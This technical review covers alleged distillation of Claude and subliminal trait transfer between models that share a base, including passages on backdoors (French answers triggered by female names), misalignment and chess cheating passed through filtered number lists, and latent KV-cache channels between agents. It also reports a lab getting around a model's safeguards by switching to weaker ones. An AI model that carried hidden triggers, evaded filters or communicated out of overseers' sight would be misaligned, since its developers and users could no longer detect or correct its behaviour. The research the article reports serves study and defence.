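The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is over permission, false accounts and scale, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence on these points. It says it identified the laboratories with "high confidence" from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but it hasn't published the logs that would let outsiders check. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and uses the campaigns to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. The allegations could still be true, but they remain unproven.

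Even if the counts of exchanges are all right, they don't measure how much the student models learned. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say how much it improved them. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million of them would total 151 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 18 trillion that the largest Qwen2.5 training runs used. Long coding sessions could make the true total much higher. Distillation on this scale would add to what a model had already learned from other text, and the gain could still be large because worked solutions by a strong model are rare in ordinary text.

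### Whether refusals cross along with skills

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distillation passes on Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. In February it said that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" those safeguards, and in September that they "do not transfer". Neither statement compares how often Claude and the accused laboratories' models refuse harmful requests.

Some safeguards can't transfer because they aren't part of the model. Anthropic runs separate programs that block dangerous requests, asks some users to prove their identity and bans accounts. A student model trained on Claude's answers can learn from these measures, at most, that some requests get no answer. It could learn the refusals that Claude itself writes, as it would any other text. But a laboratory that asks Claude for help with coding will see few refusals, and it can delete those from the training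 data.

Three tests bear on this. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a student on harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and reports that the student did not pick up its teacher's safety behaviour. This is limited evidence because the student learned little from the teacher at all. After training, its answers to medical questions were less like the teacher's on one measure of similarity (from 0.50 to 0.42) and only slightly more like them on another (from 0.32 to 0.35).

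In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), the students already refused harmful requests before distillation. Training them on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks made them better at those tasks but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the prompt template (the fixed text wrapped around each request) could make this worse. So a student can lose its own safeguards as well as fail to acquire the teacher's. The researchers trained only small sets of added weights, but they expect the same effect, perhaps of a different size, when training changes all the weights.

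Students do learn refusals from a teacher when developers set out to transfer them. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered the teacher so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. Traits can also reach a student through unrelated data, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses. Developers can also repair a student after distillation. Shubham and colleagues trained small distilled models on pairs of good and bad answers, which raised their scores for ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and for truthfulness by 2% to 5%. The models became at most 1.6% worse at predicting text. Distilled models therefore need not be unsafe, but their safety depends on work that the student's developer chooses to do.

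It therefore matters whether a developer who doesn't do that work can copy dangerous skills from another model. A teacher that refuses to write about a subject gives a student little to copy on it, but the refusal is of limited use if a comparable model will answer. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to obtain cyberattack skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, both of which it thought had weaker safeguards.

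Blocking questions about dangerous subjects may not be enough. Anthropic says its research found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. It has given no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, though, because a student already trained on biology texts could combine that knowledge with better reasoning learned from the frontier model.

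## Subliminal learning between models with the same starting weights

A student usually learns from its teacher's answers only what the answers contain. But when both models come from the same base model, the student can also pick up traits of the teacher that have no apparent connection with the answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described this effect, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

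### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) to tell a model such as OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano that it loves owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. A filter discarded every reply that wasn't a correctly formatted list. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student named owls much more often than the original model did.

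Training on any number lists might change a model's favourite animal, so the researchers also trained a control student on lists from the model without the system prompt. The owl teacher's student also preferred owls more strongly than this control did. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, when teachers wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers, and when they had acquired their preference through fine-tuning.

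In the more worrying version, the researchers made the teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it to write insecure code, which tends to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. A student trained on this teacher's number lists became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then had the teacher write out its reasoning on math problems and kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. A student trained on this reasoning also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

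*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a preference can shift in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on 10,000 lists from a copy prompted to love wolves, a student model mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's own system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when another prompt replaced it in both.

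Whether a student picks up the teacher's trait depends heavily on how the two models are related. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The lists probably don't contain a general code for owls, because if they did, which model the student was based on shouldn't matter so much.

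The student also has to train on the lists for the preference to transfer. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that in the original study a model with hundreds or even thousands of the examples in its prompt couldn't identify the animal, although training on the same examples changes a model's preference.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

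Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose both models start from the weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one weight on one output, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$.

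Now let the student train on this input to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta=\eta J^{\top}Jd$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, we take its inner product with $d$:

$$d\cdot\Delta=\eta\,d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves away from the teacher. We assumed nothing about the input, which could be a question about owls or a list of numbers. (Training on probabilities instead of raw outputs puts a weighting between $J^{\top}$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative.)

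The trait comes in through the way the teacher got its new weights. If the teacher took one gradient step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its loss on text about loving owls, then $d=-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{owl}}(\theta_0)$. The student's loss on the same owl text therefore changes by about

$$\nabla L_{\text{owl}}(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,d\cdot\Delta=-\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\lVert Jd\rVert^2$$

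which is a decrease, or at worst no change. The student gets better at predicting text about loving owls without having seen any.

If the student starts from different weights, it has its own derivative matrix, $K$. The difference between the two models' outputs now also includes a difference $r$ that existed before the teacher learned its trait. The inner product becomes

$$d\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(Kd)\cdot(r+Jd)$$

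This is no longer a square, so it can be negative. Comparing the student's step with $d$ may not even be meaningful, because weights at the same position in the two networks may have different functions.

A model with three weights is enough to show both cases. Let its owl output be $w_1$ and its number output be $w_1w_3+w_2$. The teacher learns to like owls by raising $w_1$ to 0.2, which also changes its number output. Two students then take one step with a learning rate of 0.5 to match that number output:

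| | Starting weights | Final weights | Number output | Owl output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Student with the same start | (0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student with a different start | (0, 0, −1) | (−0.1, 0.1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Both students match the teacher's number output exactly. The first also gains half of the teacher's preference for owls. The second gains a preference against owls because its third weight reverses the connection between the number and owl outputs.

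The theorem is a weak guarantee. If $Jd$ is tiny, the student hardly moves, and the proof doesn't establish how large $Jd$ is for an owl preference and number sequences. The proof also covers only one small step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the language-model students took many steps on sampled and filtered text. It doesn't directly apply to a teacher that got its trait from a system prompt, whose weights are identical to the student's, so $d$ is zero.

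### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeats this experiment 100 times to test whether the theorem's argument holds over many steps of training. The network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits in the normal way, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

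The students then classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The meaningless outputs carry information about the teacher's training because they use the same hidden layers as the digit outputs, so changing those layers during training changed all 13 outputs.

At each step, the researchers compared the gradient used to train the student with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two pointed in slightly similar directions at 78% of the steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. The student still learned to classify digits because of this small overlap. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student learned the meaningless outputs just as well.

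*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for the digit outputs. In the single-step case, the change in the student's digit outputs equals its teacher's correction multiplied by a matrix of the form $MM^{\top}$, which can't reverse the correction's overall direction. The size of $M$ depends on the number of meaningless outputs, so having too few creates a bottleneck. Random noise works better than structured images as training input because it activates more of the hidden layers. The paper reports that its experiments confirm these predictions. Over many steps, the $MM^{\top}$ form no longer holds, although part of it persists.

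### Tokens, steering vectors and noise

The digit students trained on the teacher's complete outputs, while most language-model students see only the tokens that the teacher picked. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, traces the effect to a few of these tokens. Teachers with different favourite animals would write the same token at most positions in a list, but at a few positions they would write different ones, called *divergence tokens*. For instance, if a model is almost undecided between two numbers, a system prompt about owls may tip the choice. When the researchers left the divergence tokens out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

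This study also found that transfer doesn't depend on pairs of numbers and words whose representations overlap in the output layer, so such pairs can't fully explain it. Other researchers had suggested that a number such as 087 shares part of its representation there with "owl", so that making one more likely makes the other more likely too. Training a single early layer was enough to produce transfer, which suggests that the important changes occur well before the output.

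To find out what the student learns from these tokens, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shift that a system prompt about cats causes in the teacher's hidden states and treated it as a steering vector. As the student trained, its hidden states shifted in a similar direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all the transfer, even with the system prompt in place. Steering the teacher with the vector and no system prompt produced transfer. When the researchers reversed the student's shift along the direction it had learned, its preference for the animal fell by more than half but did not always disappear.

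The theorem may also apply to prompted teachers, even though prompting doesn't change their weights. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state has the same effect as changing a bias, a weight that a layer adds to its result. If the system prompt acts mostly like a fixed vector, the teacher behaves as though its weights had changed by some $d$, and a student trained on its outputs should move the same way.

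It would also explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues steered the original model with the vectors for 16 animals. The more an animal's vector changed the model's stated preference, the better the preference for that animal transferred to a student, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the stated preference, and students didn't acquire those preferences. Students learned even random vectors from steered teachers, but a random vector has no meaning that could appear as a trait.

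In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe asked why a prompt about owls should affect a model's choice between numbers. The model might have learned a meaningful link from text. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. Or the link might be an accident of the model's particular weights. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, which supports the accidental explanation. The paper's conference listing gives 2.7 and 1.8, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The researchers tried only one way of adding noise, and they warn that accidental links may not be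 the main cause in unmodified models.

These three explanations are mostly compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Accidental links affect which numbers the teacher writes, divergence tokens are where this effect appears in the data, and the student learns to predict those tokens by learning something like a steering vector. All three imply that the data will be of little use to an unrelated model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, which come from different developers. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the number lists that Qwen had written under the same trait.

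Studies disagree about prompted teachers, however. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of steered teachers learned the teacher's vector but students of prompted teachers didn't, although they acquired the preference at least as well. The studies may disagree partly because they used different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt itself had caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' lists, and it didn't transfer the preference. At least in their models, a prompted trait seems to need a more complicated change than a single vector.

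### Small effects and failures

In language models, the effect depends on how the student trains. The experiments on open models generally use *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small change to each. LoRA writes the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the *rank*. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt, and counted how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves:

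| System prompt in training and in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own in both | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" in both | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen's own, then "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Transfer rose with the rank and then fell. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. Transfer also mostly disappeared when the prompts didn't match. The rates in the last row are above 8.9%, but they probably reflect the ChatGPT prompt rather than the training, because students trained with no system prompt gave almost the same rates when tested with that prompt.

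Nief and colleagues also switched the trained changes on and off at individual tokens. Turning them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect. The student had learned to produce the preference after a word that appeared in every training example, which would explain why the preference didn't appear with another prompt.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer in three language models when they trained all the weights. The optimiser also mattered. Training with Adam passed on the trait, but plain gradient descent did not, even though it reached a similarly low loss. This was apparently because a few weights with very large gradients dominated plain gradient descent's steps, which Adam's rescaling prevents.

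Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. This is too strong as a general claim, because the digit classifiers still learned from meaningless outputs when all their weights were trained. But for language models, their findings are a serious reason to doubt that the effect would be as strong in a large company's full training run. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell from the original GPT results whether the effect depends on LoRA.

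Results also vary between studies of the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but in Hadley and Gultepe's experiment, prompted teachers raised Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the target animal to almost 100%. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and different training settings, either of which might explain the difference.

Some traits transfer only weakly. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether students inherit a preference for a particular multiple-choice answer letter. Seven of eight models inherited the preference, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out divergence tokens reduced the shift fourfold, to a level that could be noise.

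Safety-related traits can transfer more strongly. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* steered teachers towards undesirable behaviour, trained students only on harmless data, and tested the students with 100 prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The transfer ratio, which compares the student's change with the teacher's, was 0.25 and 0.32 for Llama-2-7B-Chat once the steering passed a certain strength, and reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

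### Can the student learn something new?

The original model could already talk about owls and give harmful answers, so its student only had to become more likely to do so. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether new knowledge can transfer, using a task that the student couldn't already know. They generated a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples of the network's behaviour. The teacher then extended 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. They filtered out every text that contained a digit or a word from the original task.

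The student trained on these texts and on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, apart from tokens that the filter would have removed. The researchers scored its predictions by the share of the variation in the correct answers that they explained. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average answer. They ran three further tests, also with Qwen models:

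| What the teacher had learned | Student's data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function (score) | Word lists and ordinary answers | 0.27, best linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (% correct) | Ordinary answers | 27.3, before training | 59.8 | 95.2 |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name (% French) | Number lists | 0.0, prompts with male names | 23.5 | 95.5 |
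| Cheating at chess (% of games) | Number lists | 10.9, before training | 58.3 | nearly 100 |

The result with the random function is the best evidence that new knowledge can pass this way. Before training, the student answered in the right format only 0.1% of the time, and no text on the internet could have taught it the function. After training, it had learned more than a linear formula could express, but its predictions were still poor, and the effect was weaker with two other random functions. When the student trained only on the written tokens, without the probabilities, it scored 0.00. It had learned to answer with four whole numbers every time, but nothing useful about which ones.

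Written tokens were enough to transfer letter counting, which the model could already do, but badly. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%, which was no improvement. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a different base model, didn't improve either when it trained on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it on letter counting directly.

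The French example is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The student could already write French and recognise female names, and it learned only to connect the two. It also applied the rule 20.2% of the time to names that hadn't appeared in the teacher's training. Without the teacher's probabilities, the researchers needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers then peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

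Subliminal learning can therefore carry new knowledge, but so far only a rough version of it, and only with a lot of data. Transferring a preference that the model can already express takes as few as 10,000 number lists, while transferring the random function took 260,000 texts together with their probabilities. This difference makes sense because the student needs to find roughly one direction in its hidden states to shift a preference, but needs many precise changes to reproduce an arbitrary function. None of these experiments transferred an exact fact, such as an invented name or date.

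The random function also shows the limits of the steering-vector explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector directly on the task, and it scored 0.39, about the same as the student. When they shifted every input by 0.5, to values between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score fell to 0.11 but the student's only to 0.29. The student must have learned something that a single vector added at one layer doesn't capture.

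### Filtering text written by a related model

Developers often have one variant of a model write training data for another and remove the harmful examples before training. Filtering works well against content that is visible in the text, but subliminal traits are carried by choices that look arbitrary, such as which of two equally plausible numbers the teacher wrote. Deleting every mention of owls doesn't change those choices. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits by asking language models to classify the data and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably.

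Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the problem isn't confined to number lists. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave teachers unusual habits and measured how often their students reported the same habits when questioned. Filtering out examples that openly showed the habit made no significant difference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tried. It also reports that its method, STIFLE, can identify and prevent the transfer without harming the student's performance.

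Other defences work only in some circumstances. Kitkana and Arora blocked the transfer almost completely, but only because they knew which trait to look for and could compute its gradient. Keeping the student close to the original model early in training had worked in small language models, but it lowered the digit students' accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of a steered teacher's trait in the gradients that its data produced, but found none for prompted teachers. Changing the wording of the prompts usually suppresses the transfer, according to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. Blank and colleagues found that a biased teacher could pass on its preference even when it was paraphrasing existing text.

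Testing the finished student is necessary, but it can also miss what the student learned. The student with the French backdoor answered in French only when the prompt contained a female name, so a tester who didn't think of names would have missed it. In the study of answer letters, Phi-3-medium acquired a clear internal representation of the bias, but its answers didn't show the bias.

A simpler precaution is to have a model with a different base write the training data, since transfer between unrelated models has mostly failed. This requires knowing the models' training history, because two models with different names can share an ancestor, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably do. If the laboratories accused of distilling Claude started from their own base models, their models are unlikely to have picked up Claude's hidden traits this way. A developer that uses one of its own models to write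 training data for another variant of the same base is at greater risk, even if the data looks harmless.

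## Passing internal state between models with the same base

A student needs thousands of training examples to pick up a trait from a related teacher. Models with the same base can also pass on information without any training, because one can continue from the KV cache that another has filled. Exact copies can reuse the whole cache, but different fine-tunes of one base can reuse only part of each other's caches without a large loss of accuracy.

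### How a copy reads another copy's cache

A model that has read a long document stores keys and values for every token at every layer, called the KV cache. To transfer the cache, a program loads it into the same layers of a second copy of the model and numbers the copy's new tokens from where the cache ends. The second copy's queries then match against the loaded keys as usual. For an exact copy, the benefit is the time saved by not processing the document again. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes 4 seconds to process a 40,000-token input on an A100 chip, but only 0.08 seconds when it reuses a stored cache.

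The numbering matters because most current models build a token's position into its key. The usual method, *rotary position encoding*, rotates the key by a fixed amount for each position. If $R$ is the rotation for one position, the model stores a key $k$ at position $p$ as $R^pk$ and turns a query $q$ at position $s$ into $R^sq$. The score between them is

$$(R^{s}q)\cdot(R^{p}k)=q\cdot R^{\,p-s}k$$

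so it depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

This causes a problem when a receiver uses caches from two senders that have read different documents, because both senders numbered their tokens from 0. If the first document has 100 tokens, the program must rotate every key of the second by a further 100 positions. Otherwise, the two documents would occupy the same positions. Chen and colleagues remove the senders' rotations, join the caches and apply new rotations in sequence. The values contain no rotation, so they need no change. Even then, the joined cache differs from the one a single model would compute by reading both documents, because the tokens of the second document never attended to those of the first.

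### LatentMAS

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, used cache sharing to build whole teams of agents. Their system, LatentMAS, runs several copies of one model with different instructions. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain:

1. The planner reads its instructions and the question, which fills its cache.
2. Instead of picking a token, the planner feeds its final hidden state $h$ back in as the next input. The first layer expects an embedding, and final hidden states look different from embeddings, so the planner first converts $h$ with a matrix $W_a$:

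$$e=hW_a,\qquad W_a\approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$$

3. The planner repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting hidden states *latent thoughts*. Each one adds keys and values to the cache, as a written token would.
4. A program places the planner's entire cache in front of the critic's at every layer. The critic adds its own instructions and latent thoughts, and passes everything on to the refiner, which does the same.
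5. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer as text.

$W_{\text{in}}$ holds the embedding of each token, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vector that the model uses to score that token as output, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. $W_a$ is therefore the matrix that comes closest to turning every token's scoring vector into that token's embedding. LatentMAS computes $W_a$ once from the existing weights, so it needs no training.

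*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how the message gets longer with each agent in a chain of four. If each agent reads 300 tokens and adds 40 latent thoughts, the planner passes on 340 positions, the critic 680 and the refiner 1,020. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, 1,020 positions take up about 150 megabytes. Liu identifies the burden of transferring the cache as the method's limitation, and *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) proposes compressing the cache for this reason.

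Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks. Compared with a single model, they report average accuracy gains of 14.6% for the chain and 13.3% for a second arrangement, in which mathematics, code and science experts report to a summariser. Compared with the same teams communicating in text, the gains were 2.8% and 4.6%. LatentMAS also produced 70.8% and 83.7% fewer output tokens than the text teams and ran 4 and 4.3 times as fast. The table gives some of the results for a chain of Qwen3-8B models:

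| Benchmark | Accuracy (%), single model | Accuracy (%), text team | Accuracy (%), LatentMAS | Seconds, single model | Seconds, text team | Seconds, LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 449 | 1,739 | 543 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 266 | 2,059 | 703 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 476 | 1,923 | 928 |
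| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 1,064 | 3,628 | 1,275 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 421 | 2,808 | 688 |

Most of the gain over a single model also appears when the team communicates in text, so the latent channel can't explain it. The average gains appear to be relative increases, because LatentMAS beats the text team by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points across the 24 Qwen3 results in the tables for the chain. Some differences also depend on very few questions, such as the 3.4-point gain on AIME 2024, which amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

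The speed advantage over text teams is much larger and appears on every benchmark, though a single model was usually faster still. Latent thoughts save time because each agent takes at most 80 steps, whereas agents that write out their reasoning may need thousands. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under an assumption about how hidden states encode meaning, reasoning in latent thoughts can be 377 times as efficient as reasoning in text for Qwen3-8B. The small gain in accuracy over text suggests that the agents used little of this capacity, or that the benchmarks didn't require it.

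### Different fine-tunes of one base

Liu, Huang and colleagues built DroidSpeak to share caches between models that have the same architecture but different weights. For example, a coding agent and a testing agent may be different fine-tunes of one base, and both need to read the same conversation. If the testing agent could reuse the coding agent's cache, it wouldn't have to process the conversation again.

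In tests of eight pairs of related models, the receiver was better at the task than the sender, but its accuracy fell sharply when it reused the sender's entire cache. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents, most receivers lost more than half their score. They still did better than the senders did alone.

The researchers looked for the source of the damage by reusing the cache of one layer at a time while the receiver computed the rest. Most layers made little difference, but an average of 11% were *critical*, meaning that reusing their cache lowered the receiver's score by more than 10%. That is three or four layers in a 32-layer model. In one pair of Llama-3-8B variants, layer 23 was by far the most sensitive. The critical layers differed between pairs but were largely the same across inputs for a given pair, so a developer can identify them once per pair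 and apply the result to new texts.

DroidSpeak recomputes the critical layers while it loads the rest for reuse, so the two delays overlap. It let receiving models begin their answers up to 3.1 times sooner and let the system handle up to four times as many requests, with negligible loss of quality.

In practice, a receiver has to recompute more than the 11%. *LRAgent* (2026), which uses DroidSpeak as a baseline, reports that DroidSpeak best balances speed and accuracy when it recomputes 33% of the layers. In the paper's own tests, that meant 11 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12 of the 36 in Ministral-8B-Instruct. Small errors from many reused layers probably add up in a way that testing single layers can't detect. Recomputing a layer also requires the hidden states that enter it. A receiver that skipped the layers below doesn't have these, so the sender must supply them.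 They take up about twice as much space as one layer's keys and values.

These results help explain why a component that worked with caches from one variant of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with caches from another, even though the two sets of caches were very similar. Average similarity can be high even when the few sensitive layers don't match.

A model can use a received cache for its current task, but the cache does not change the model's weights. A developer can save the cache and load it again later, but if the model has been fine-tuned in the meantime, the cache now comes from a different variant, and reusing it brings the losses that DroidSpeak was built to avoid. Knowledge that has to survive such updates is safer stored as text.

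### How much of the cache a receiver needs

The receivers in DroidSpeak could have read the shared text themselves. A receiver with no other access to the text depends far more on the cache, as Chen and colleagues showed with two copies of Qwen3-4B. The sender read a question without writing anything. The receiver got the sender's cache and had to answer with or without the question in its own prompt.

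The cache consists of 288 groups, one for each of the 8 sets of keys and values in each of the 36 layers. To rank the groups, the researchers switched off random selections of about 5% of the sender's attention heads, 200 times in all, and estimated how much each head contributed to accuracy. They then kept the groups with the highest ranking and set the rest to zero:

| Receiver | Groups kept | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | Algebra (%) |
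|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the question | 10 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 69.9 |
| Has read the question | 50 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 57.7 |
| Has read the question | all 288 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 69.8 |
| Has not read the question | 250 | 83.4 | 90.4 | 68.6 |
| Has not read the question | all 288 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 69.4 |

Receivers that had read the question did nearly as well with 10 groups as with all of them, but those that hadn't read it still did badly with 150 and recovered only with considerably more.

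Ten groups chosen at random gave almost the same results (88.4% on GSM8K) as 10 well-chosen ones, so a receiver that has the question hardly needs the cache. The well-chosen groups' results therefore don't show that those groups contain the most important parts of the message. With 50 random groups, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 60.5%, which suggests that part of a cache can be worse than almost none. This may be because zeroing a group doesn't remove it, since a key of zero gets a score of zero, which the softmax still turns into a share of the attention. The experiment doesn't measure how much the cache helps a receiver that has the question, because the scores for receivers without a cache came from separate runs.

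### Testing whether the receiver uses the message

If a receiver can do well without most of a cache, an improvement after receiving one may have little to do with what the cache contains. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this on LatentMAS by replacing the message just before it reached the final agent. The agent answered each question under four conditions:

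- with no message
- with a message that the sender had produced for a different question from the same test, of about the same length
- with a message that the agent had produced for itself by the same method and with the same amount of computation
- with the sender's message for the current question

Comparing the sender's message with no message gives the overall effect. The message from the other question splits this effect into two parts. Any change in accuracy that remains with the wrong message can't depend on the content for the current question, and the difference between the right and the wrong message is the value of that content. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the split in percentage points was

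$$\underbrace{-1.00}_{\text{overall effect}}=\underbrace{-6.17}_{\text{wrong message vs. none}}+\underbrace{5.17}_{\text{right message vs. wrong}}$$

The message seemed to make almost no difference, but only because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Receiving any message at all did harm, and the right content made up for most of it. The other results, again in percentage points, were:

| Model and benchmark | Overall effect | Wrong message vs. none | Right message vs. wrong |
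|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, both parts changed sign with the larger model. The largest overall gains were on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and more than half of each gain remained when the message was about a different problem. This may be because the cache also includes the sender's instructions to plan or criticise, which are the same for every question and could help the final agent with any problem.

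The self-generated message tests whether the useful content has to come from a separate agent. In LatentMAS the sender and receiver have the same weights, so the receiver may be able to produce equally good thoughts itself. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the sender's message scored 2 points lower than the receiver's own, although this could be chance. The sender's message scored 5.17 points higher than the wrong message, so its content mattered, but using a second agent added nothing measurable. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message scored 10 points higher than the receiver's own, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 20 points. It also scored 10 points higher than no message, so the receiver's own message was no better than none. Since the weights were identical, the sender's advantage presumably came from its different instructions.

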